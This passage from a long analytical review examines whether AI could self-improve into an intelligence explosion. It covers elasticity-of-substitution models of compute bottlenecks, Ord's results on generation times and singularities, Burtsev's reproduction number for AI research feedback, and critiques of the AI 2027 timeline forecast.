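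This shortcut weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction. The estimate then depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices and training computing power, so it can't show what companies do when they can run more or fewer frontier experiments. The staff figures also include people who do no research, some of the wages come from job advertisements, and spending may have responded to progress as well as driven it. Whitfill and Wu call for caution for these reasons, and because they assumed CES from the start.

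In these data, computing power became more plentiful relative to researchers, whereas the reverse would happen in an intelligence explosion with fixed hardware. Under CES, σ is the same in both cases, but the data don't test that assumption.

### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

The difference between the two equations matters because software progress might relieve the bottleneck by itself. Forethought notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling efficiency halves the computing power each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Research labour doubles too, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. In the example above, the growth exponent returns to 1.1 even when σ is 0.5.

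If experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models, better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them on the same hardware, because the algorithms improve the largest training runs as much as the experiments. Much of the dispute about σ is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. The apparent lack of a slowdown is good evidence against perfect complements, but only if researchers can measure algorithmic progress well enough to notice one.

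*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post published by Epoch AI, supports the opposite view. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and ran some small tests. They found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. But researchers made those advances while their supply of chips was growing, so the history doesn't show what they would have found if they had been forced to use less computing power.

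### Experiments that could separate the forms

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that more statistical work on the existing data would add little. Their calculation for Epoch AI shows that the result depends heavily on the weights as well as on the functional form. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending at leading laboratories goes on computing power, and use this share as its weight in a Cobb-Douglas equation. Labour's weight is then one third, which cuts the effective return to research by a factor of three and puts all their central estimates below 1. Forethought also used Cobb-Douglas, but judged the returns comfortably high enough for an explosion.

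Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves its software. They also want to test how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, computing power is less of a bottleneck than it seems. Other experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately, because an explosion is less likely if most past software progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues also list data as a possible bottleneck, though they cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

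In both forms, doubling labour and computing power together doubles research effort, so how much the scarcer input limits research depends only on the ratio between them. An experiment with randomised budgets can easily make that ratio extreme by giving a team a hundredth of its usual computing power. Nobody can give a laboratory a hundred times as many researchers. With equal weights, the team's research output would fall to 10 per cent of its usual level under Cobb-Douglas and to 2 per cent with σ at 0.5. That difference is large enough to measure, unlike the difference after one doubling of labour.

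The result could still be misleading. A team used to plentiful computing power might need a year to learn to work without it, in which case a short trial would make the inputs look more complementary than they are. Ho and Whitfill warn that checking whether an improvement works at frontier scale takes enough chips for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. They don't expect experiments to settle the whole debate. One commenter on the post doubted that experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its weakness at learning on the job.

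### The weak-links argument

Human work could be a bottleneck too. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends the task model of Aghion and colleagues, in which the scarcest kind of work limits total output. In this version, companies switch a task to machines when that becomes cheaper, so the pace of automation depends on the growth of ideas. The model's numbers come from US history.

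Even unlimited productivity at some tasks adds little in this model. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity at half of all the work people do, or about a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. The second figure is very sensitive to σ. It would be 50 per cent with σ at 0.5, more than threefold with σ at 0.75, and unlimited at 1.

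Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. First, nearly all of the many studies of how easily capital replaces labour find an elasticity below 1. One survey of the literature puts the mean at 0.3, and more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates include companies switching tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Second, the share of US income that goes to the owners of computers peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent, although a chip today holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. When something becomes vastly more plentiful and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, it is probably a poor substitute for everything else.

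To measure past automation, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

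Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". In their robustness checks, halving the automation rate that ChatGPT reported reduces the minimum advantage of machines from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. That would change the growth forecast but not the weak-links mechanism.

### The growth path this implies

If AI continues the historical pattern, they project that economic growth will rise from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and that incomes in 2060 will be 13 per cent higher than if the growth rate had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, they project that growth will pass 6 per cent by 2030 and approach 10 per cent by 2040. In this faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. In a talk in May 2026, Jones gave a newer figure of 13 per cent for growth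 in 2040 in the faster case.

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number Φ, and growth explodes when it is above 1. They give an approximation:

Φ ≈ [people's productivity growth + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / output growth

If people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, 1.7 per cent of remaining tasks are automated each year, output grows by 3 per cent a year and σ is 0.3, then Φ is 0.98. Changing σ alone to 0.5 raises Φ to 1.3. Even the historical pattern is therefore close to the threshold of 1, and a modest increase in σ moves it above. An explosion with Φ only slightly above 1 would be very slow, so this affects the distant future more than the next few decades.

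Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 per cent of all tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, but if machines can do everything, it explodes. In the historical case, these two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so past growth is almost no help in judging which is right.

These forecasts are of national income, not AI capability. Jones and Tonetti's model does include research, funded from output that automation makes cheaper, but it has a single stock of ideas for the whole economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that such a model can't represent AI that specifically improves AI. Software could in principle improve a thousandfold while a shortage of electricians held back the rest of the economy.

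The same mechanism could operate inside an AI laboratory. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology supplies more AI labour from each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

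With a fixed number of people, the ceiling on research output rises only when the human-only share of tasks shrinks. Suppose AI labour is unlimited and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. If the human-only share halves, output quadruples. It doubles because twice as many people work on each remaining human task, and doubles again because half as many tasks limit output. More copies of the same AI would add nothing. A low σ therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, provided that AI becomes able to do new kinds of research work quickly enough.

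### Replies to the bottleneck arguments

Coey's main reply is that companies will aim innovation at the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed schedule, so nobody can concentrate on the task that holds up the rest. Jones explains in a talk that companies would want to do so because weak links are scarce and earn high returns. But companies have had this incentive for a long time, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. Coey's reply therefore works only if AI makes these efforts more successful than before.

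Coey thinks AI might change the idea production function. It could change the exponents by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better directions. AI systems could also count as digital workers, a third input that grows much faster than the human workforce. This resembles the Lucas critique, because parameters estimated from an economy of human researchers may no longer hold once AI systems do research too. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

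Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to one of Jones's talks, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human work. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general labour around 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines do everything, so the dispute is over when that happens. Bayesian Investor's evidence is mostly the rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which the post claims will carry over to physical ones. The blogger also expects limits such as energy to remain, and the elasticity would still determine how much those limits constrain growth.

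The corresponding reply for computing power is that laboratories can change how they do research. Forethought notes that studies covering longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, and cites Jones's 2003 explanation. At first, extra workers queue for the same equipment, but in time people invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. AI researchers could stop unpromising experiments early, design better ones and rely more on small ones. Forethought suggests that very fast AI systems might reorganise research within days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because the systems would have to wait for experiments to finish to learn whether the new methods worked.

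Forethought also objects to the size of the extrapolation. Economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. Their estimates also cover changes in the number of workers, not in how well or how fast workers think. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every colleague were as good as the best one.

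The point about extrapolation is correct, but it applies equally to Cobb-Douglas, which is CES with σ fixed at 1. Forethought replaces the economists' estimates with a judgement about the maximum speed of research. With equal weights, published estimates of σ from about 0.45 to 0.87 imply that unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress by at most 2 to 100 times. Forethought finds a limit below 10 times implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which suggests a σ between 0.83 and 1. This judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. Hanson criticised this kind of appeal to realism, though this one is more specific than most.

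Forethought concludes that bottlenecks in this range would matter little until labour had increased about 100,000-fold, which is doubtful. With σ at 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour yields a third as much research as under Cobb-Douglas. More importantly, the elasticity of research with respect to labour has by then fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, and whether progress accelerates depends on this elasticity. An explosion could therefore stop accelerating long before research approached its maximum speed. Forethought's own forecast is a cautious 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training computing power will rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

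### What each side treats as decisive

Economists who expect bottlenecks put most weight on long records from many industries. Jones stresses that 150 years of automation, including electricity and computers, have not raised US growth above about 2 per cent a year. Those who expect an explosion give more weight to the last few years of AI progress, which they think departed from the earlier pattern. Bayesian Investor points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

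Neither side has a comparable record on computing power. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* replaces CES with an equation closer to Jones's, but the equation's most important unknown has no historical analogue, and nobody can measure it yet. The post attributes much of the disagreement between prominent forecasters to different intuitions about that number.

Spending shares come closest to a common test of whether inputs can replace each other, but the results so far conflict. Across the US economy, computers became cheaper and their share of income fell, which suggests that they complement other inputs. In the four AI laboratories, computing power became cheaper but its share of research spending rose, which suggests that it can substitute for human work, unless the input that matters is frontier-sized experiments.

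The same test will become more informative as AI labour gets cheaper. Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on AI researchers and on experiments, and AI labour then becomes a hundred times cheaper relative to experiments. If σ is 0.5, AI labour's share of that spending should fall to 9 per cent. Under Cobb-Douglas it should stay at 50 per cent, and if σ is 2 it should rise to 99 per cent. A laboratory could check this in its accounts if it recorded the two kinds of spending separately.

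## Do the conclusions survive time steps, ceilings and a change of scale?

Most of the models described so far treat AI progress as a continuous flow that follows one equation at every level of A. In August 2026 Ord examined what happens without that simplification by letting f(A) take forms other than a power of A, modeling progress as a series of separate AI generations, putting limits on capability and speed, and changing the scale for A. He concluded that singular growth is much harder to achieve than the economists' models suggest, but that super-exponential growth is not.

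### Between exponential and singular growth

Ord tests for a singularity with the integral of 1/f(A), which gives the time A takes to climb from its starting level to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The test also requires f(A) to stay above zero as A increases without limit. If f(A) = A^p, the integral is finite whenever p is above 1, so power-law models exclude growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

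For A log A, the integral up to level A grows like log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no limit. If time is measured in years, A squares itself every 0.69 years. Starting from 10, it reaches 100 after 0.69 years, 10,000 after 1.4 and 100 million after 2.1. After ten squarings it has more than a thousand digits, but every squaring takes the same time, so A never reaches infinity.

This equation belongs to an infinite family. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, a further logarithm gives a quadruple one, and none of them is singular. But raising the last factor in any of them to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity. Measurements near this border are of little use, because equations on either side of it can have the same elasticity. The elasticity of A log A is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.14 when A is 1,000. The elasticity of A(log A)² is 1 +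 2/log A, which is 1.14 when A is a million. A modeller who assumed a power law would report an exponent of 1.14 for both, although only the second equation reaches infinity in finite time.

Ord also gives a mechanism that would produce A log A, where A is the number of AI researchers. Each researcher would contribute in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had proposed the same split between a quantity and its logarithm. But Ord admits that duplicated work or harder problems could easily change the result. If each 1 per cent rise in A also slowed research by 0.1 per cent, growth would be faster than exponential only until A reached about 22,000, and slower than exponential after that. On these grounds alone, he would regard the whole class as little more than "an interesting footnote".

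### When AI improves in generations

His stronger argument is about how long each feedback cycle takes. When a microphone is 30 metres from its own loudspeaker, a cycle takes about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. These steps are too short to hear, so a continuous equation describes the howl well. In AI research, each cycle may take months or years, because someone has to train a model or build a chip before it can help with the next one.

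Let Aₙ be the level after n generations. The growth equation becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

No choice of f can make this infinite after a finite number of steps, because each step adds a finite amount to a finite total. If every generation takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years. The number of generations in ten years is also finite if the generation time varies but never falls below some positive minimum.

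In the earlier example, p is 1.1 and A starts out growing at 100 per cent a year. Suppose each generation takes six months and adds to A what six months of growth would add at the speed A had when the generation began.

| Year | A in the continuous equation | A with six-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 7 | 169,000 | 1,520 |
| 9 | 10 billion | 33,000 |
| 10 | infinite | about 206,000 |

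Modelling growth in generations delays the thousandfold rise only modestly, from year 5 to year 7, but drastically changes the later part of the forecast. With generations, steeper equations also stay finite. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the next five generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million.

A singularity becomes possible again if the generation time itself shrinks towards zero. Ord writes Tₙ for the time the nth generation takes and ΔAₙ for the amount it adds, and proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

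- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations are complete by any given date, and since each adds a finite gain, A is still finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A has a ceiling. If the times have a finite sum and the gains an infinite one, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before then.

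A singularity requires both conditions. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2, as in the speed explosion credited to Solomonoff. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so they rule out a singularity however much each generation gains. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are large enough because they also add up to infinity. The gain per generation can therefore shrink, provided that the generations shorten quickly enough.

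Ord illustrates how sharp the border is with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second case is singular. But if A starts at 1 in both, it has 620 digits shortly after the end of year 2 in the first case, while in the second it has gained only about 516 by year 100, seven months before it becomes infinite. So although the theorem is correct, using it to decide which process is more dangerous would give the wrong answer.

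Modellers often track doubling times, which can be misleading here. If A starts at 2 and is squared in each six-month generation, it doubles once in the first generation, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The doubling time halves with each generation and tends to zero, but each generation still takes six months.

For the same reason, rising growth rates don't imply a singularity. Ord imagines that some measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. A reader of the economic models might call this hyperbolic. If the pattern continued, though, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. (The formula treats the percentages as continuous rates and gives a 1,300-fold rise after a year. Literal monthly gains give a 310-fold rise.)

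Three months of perfect data would be enough to reject a power law in this example, because a hyperbola that grew by 10 and then 20 per cent would reach infinity before the end of the third month. But a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the end of the fourth month could grow by 12, 18 and 32 per cent in the first three, and hardly any measure of AI is precise enough to distinguish those figures from Ord's.

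### Floors and ceilings

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. One loop of improvement in AI research can take decades if it requires a successor to today's chip-printing technology, months if it requires better methods of initial training, or seconds if it only changes the software scaffold around a finished model. But he expects an AI's gains from rewriting its own scaffold to run out soon if the model inside stays the same.

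A minimum generation time turns a singularity into slower growth. Suppose each generation improves A by 50 per cent, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before until generation time reaches the minimum.

| Shortest possible generation | Generations stop shortening after | A by then | Growth from then on | A at year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31 months | 17 | fivefold a year | 657 |
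| 1 month | 51 months | 1,480 | 130-fold a year | 57,000 |
| 1 week | 58 months | 288,000 | over a billionfold a year | 11 million |
| No minimum | never | – | – | infinite |

All four rows are identical for the first 31 months, so early data can't be used to estimate the floor. A forecaster would instead have to ask which steps in training, testing and manufacturing can't go any faster. This is a more practical question than whether f(A) grows faster than A log A.

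The answer differs between feedback loops. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last. Software has the shortest delays because a new generation needs only a new training run. Chip production has the longest because it needs new factories. If software gains ran out first, further growth would depend on the slower loops, so the time between generations could get longer during an explosion.

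Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, generation times fall towards a limit set by machine speed, and growth is super-exponential. Once generation times reach that limit, growth settles into a much faster exponential and eventually levels off in an S-curve. A hyperbola could therefore fit the accelerating phase well but be wrong about all the later phases.

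The steady machine-speed phase depends on every generation improving A by the same proportion. Ord finds this plausible but notes that other patterns are possible. Hanson's list of ideas gives a reason to doubt it, because a system that has used up its easy improvements may gain less from each generation. If later generations gained more, growth would keep accelerating despite the floor.

Ord objects to the common assumption that the only ceiling on A is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. But an explosion could stop well below that level. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible version that falls far short of what physics allows. Training data may lack the information that some skills require, or the first system may have flaws that its successors inherit.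 Different explosions could therefore end at different levels.

Jones's equation can't represent any of this, because harder problems slow A down in it but never stop it. Ord adds a braking term like the one in the logistic equation:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Growth stops where f(A) equals K. In the ordinary logistic curve, gains begin to shrink when A is at half its final level, one doubling before the end. With f(A) = A², they keep growing until A is at 71 per cent of its final level, only half a doubling before the end. A faster explosion would thus stop with less warning.

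### What changes when the scale changes

All of these results depend on a number for A, and AI researchers have no agreed way to assign one, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. François Chollet, for example, defines it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently rather than as the skills themselves. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking wouldn't determine how far apart the numbers should be, a problem that Ord thinks people have paid less attention to.

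If A doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so growth that is exponential in A is linear in log A. Chess ratings are a logarithmic scale of this kind. If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, it follows a double exponential, but log A grows only exponentially. In the example where A grows by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent, log A rises with the square of time, which is slower than exponential. Whether AI progress is super-exponential therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

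Replacing a measure with its logarithm doesn't remove a singularity. If A goes to infinity in year 5, so does log A. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does, and shows that if one of them has a singularity, the other has one at the same time. He concludes that someone looking for a singularity can use either a measure or its logarithm.

That is true of the integral test, but not of the elasticities that researchers can measure. In terms of B = log A, the equation dA/dt = kA^1.1 becomes dB/dt = k e^(0.1B), whose elasticity with respect to B is 0.1B. If A starts at 1, this elasticity stays below 1 until A has risen 22,000-fold, even though A is on course from the start to reach infinity in finite time. A power law that holds on one scale also fails on the other, so a modeller who assumes one has to justify the scale as well. The calibration by Cunningham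 and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because rescaling capability raises one of its elasticities and lowers another by the same factor.

Even just before a singularity, A can be small on a logarithmic scale. If A = 1/(1 − t), with t in years, then A becomes infinite at t = 1, but one second earlier A is about 32 million and its natural log is only about 17.

Some measures can reach infinity even when nothing unusual happens. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it fails. Suppose an AI fails at 10 per cent of one-hour tasks and its failure rate falls by 2 percentage points a year. It averages 10 hours of work per failure at first, then 12.5, 17, 25 and 50 hours in successive years, and after five years it never fails. This measure follows a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 2, while the share of tasks completed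 rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent.

Physicists call the first kind of infinity a coordinate singularity because it comes from the choice of measure. For example, the edge of a black hole looked like a real singularity in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations, and physicists took decades to establish that other coordinates remove it. Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be poor at learning on the job or at anything else the test leaves out.

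The gap between efficiency and intelligence is an example of the same problem. When A stands for computational efficiency, as in the economic models, a singularity means unlimited AI labour from a fixed stock of chips, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He doubts that unlimited labour would produce every ability, because much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists.

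Ord nevertheless regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. This is reasonable once AI can do every part of the research, as the models assume. Before then, efficiency gains only multiply the labour for tasks that AI can already do, so the models may overstate progress. Ord concludes that nobody has yet modelled an actual explosion of intelligence.

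### Does it matter what happens at infinity?

The integral test and the theorem both depend on every level of A up to infinity, so Ord concludes that local measurements cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of f. He suggests also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far generation times can fall. He proposes that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

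His conclusion is right about singularities. For most practical purposes, however, a forecaster needs to know when A will have risen a thousandfold, which depends only on f(A) between A's current level and a thousand times that level. If the elasticity in the first example dropped from 1.2 to 0.8 after the millionfold rise, there would no longer be a singularity, but growth up to that point would be the same.

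Local measurements don't cover the next thousandfold rise either, so this reply doesn't restore the confidence that Ord removed. But it only assumes that the elasticity holds for ten more doublings, rather than forever, and researchers could check how often elasticities in other technologies have stayed stable for that long.

Ord makes a similar point about danger. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year, yet this change would not cross any of the thresholds in his paper.

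### A model with a delay and a frontier

A second paper gives the local question a central place. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small advance in AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next development cycle. He measures capability by the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks, on a logarithmic scale, and calls it x. His growth equation is

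dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ

Here b is the basic productivity of research, f(x) falls as the remaining problems get harder, and Φ is the boost from AI. The boost depends on the capability that AI had one development cycle earlier. By analogy with epidemics, Burtsev defines a reproduction number:

R_AI = g / h

If the cost of the tasks falls by 1 per cent, the feedback from better AI eventually speeds up research by g per cent, and harder problems slow it by h per cent. g includes only improvements that remain after testing, training and deployment. Each cycle's advance is larger than the last when R_AI is above 1 and smaller when it is below 1.

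This condition partly restates earlier work in new terms. With no delay and constant g and h, setting A = e^x gives dA/dt = b A^(1 + g − h), which is the equation Ord derived from Jones, with g in place of λ and h in place of β. In that case, R_AI is the return to research, r. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold.

The model's main addition is the delay, which means a small advance can grow by at most a factor of R_AI in each cycle, however much labour and computing power a laboratory applies. If R_AI is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the advance's effect can't double in less than ten months. Amplification is far slower just above the threshold. If R_AI is 1.1, the cycle is still six months, and problems get harder fast enough to erode an advance at 100 per cent a year by themselves, doubling takes about 11 years. A laboratory could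 therefore cross the threshold without anyone noticing. It could also progress very fast while below the threshold by hiring more people and buying more chips, because in the basic model these additions speed up the feedback and the rate at which problems get harder equally.

Burtsev also gives each research paradigm a frontier at x = 1, where f(x) falls to zero. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, sets the cycle at six months, and varies only the feedback strength. The peak values of R_AI below follow from his equations.

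| Strength of feedback | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

None of these paths is singular. The third is above the threshold only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well before AGI, yet it takes a sixth as long as the first to get from AGI to superintelligence. In the second, R_AI stays well below 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. These results support the objection that classifying models by their behavior at infinity leaves out most of what matters. They also count against treating R_AI = 1 as the line between harmless and dangerous, because feedback has large effects on both sides of it.

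As Burtsev says, the numbers are illustrative. He chose the 24 years to match expert surveys, and no direct measurements constrain the strength of the feedback or how quickly problems get harder. Every explosion in the model ends because of the frontier he assumed. Hardness grows without limit as x approaches 1, so it eventually outweighs any bounded feedback. If each advance instead made later work harder by a constant percentage, R_AI would not have to fall. Burtsev partly allows for this, since he expects new paradigms to move the frontier outwards and perhaps start another burst of growth.

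He then models several linked laboratories and finds that together they can be above the threshold even when each is below it, as with the software and chip fields described earlier. In one scenario, three laboratories that share advances freely get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though the sharing laboratories put 20 per cent less effort into research. Measuring R_AI inside a single company could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

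### How others have framed the question

Published replies to Ord's theorem are hard to find, but several recent works define an explosion in ways to which the theorem doesn't apply. Moskovsky Komsomolets, in *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), reports on a paper by more than 20 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as a sharp acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, likewise describes the singularity hypothesis in terms of a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Under either definition, a process can be an explosion even if its generation time never falls below a month.

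Sceptics also rely on local evidence. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He allows that breakthroughs could change this and calls for better data. If his estimate is right, there is good reason not to expect self-sustaining acceleration from present systems. By Ord's argument, an explosion could still happen later, because the loop may strengthen as AI takes over more of the research.

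In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi advises against any plan that works only if superintelligence arrives in 2027 or only if it doesn't, because observations of past progress are noisy and small differences in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, expresses doubt that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. It also quotes METR's guess, from a report on Anthropic, that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the company's recent acceleration. Such an estimate is more informative than a growth curve alone because it separates the feedback from the effect of extra chips. But the report relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's own capability index, so outsiders can't easily check whether the acceleration would look the same on another scale.

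## Did published forecasts hold up when their form was changed?

Forecasters have used equations like these to make dated predictions, and in three cases they published enough detail for others to change an equation and see how far the prediction moved. The best known is the model behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

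### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts from 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80 per cent success, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 20,000 hours, or ten working years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought 250 hours, or a month and a half of work, would be enough.

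They allowed for three trends. Doubling times could stay the same, lengthen by 10 per cent with each doubling, or shorten by 10 per cent. If they shorten, the time for all the doublings together is a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After n doublings, 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months have passed. This total never quite gets to 45, however large n is, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of them. In general, with a first doubling time T₀ and a reduction α, the horizon H at time t is

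H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

and it becomes infinite at T₀/α. This is the power-law equation again, with a growth exponent of about 1.15 when α is 10 per cent. The table shows what each trend implies before the model's other adjustments.

| Each doubling takes | 250 hours after | 20,000 hours after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent less time | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
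| the same time | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 10 per cent more time | 71 months | 168 months | never |

If doubling times shorten, reaching Lifland's target takes less than eight months longer than reaching Jurkovic's, although Lifland's is 80 times as high. Lifland gave shortening and constant doubling times a probability of 45 per cent each, while Jurkovic gave shortening times 40 per cent and constant times 50 per cent. The forecast therefore included some uncertainty about the functional form, but every simulation with shortening times made each doubling exactly 10 per cent shorter than the one before.

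### The grounds for the curve

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the time until the horizon becomes infinite, T₀/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. An AI that started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, 60 billion times shorter, would still reach 250 hours within 45 months. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

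Lifland answered that anyone who started from a much lower horizon should also give the shortening trend a lower probability, because the arguments for it concern long tasks. This is reasonable, but it implies that the curve is a local approximation, and the equation doesn't specify the range over which it is accurate.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for the shortening trend. Horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months since 2019. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less additional skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal replied that the recent speed-up could equally be a move to a faster exponential or a temporary boost from a new training method. He also doubted that long tasks become progressively easier for language models, because the models learn from examples and there are far more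 examples and tutorials for short tasks. Neither side had measured how much harder each doubling is.

A third reason was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If companies held older models longer before release, the models were trained further apart than they were released, and progress was slower than it looked. The authors withdrew the argument.

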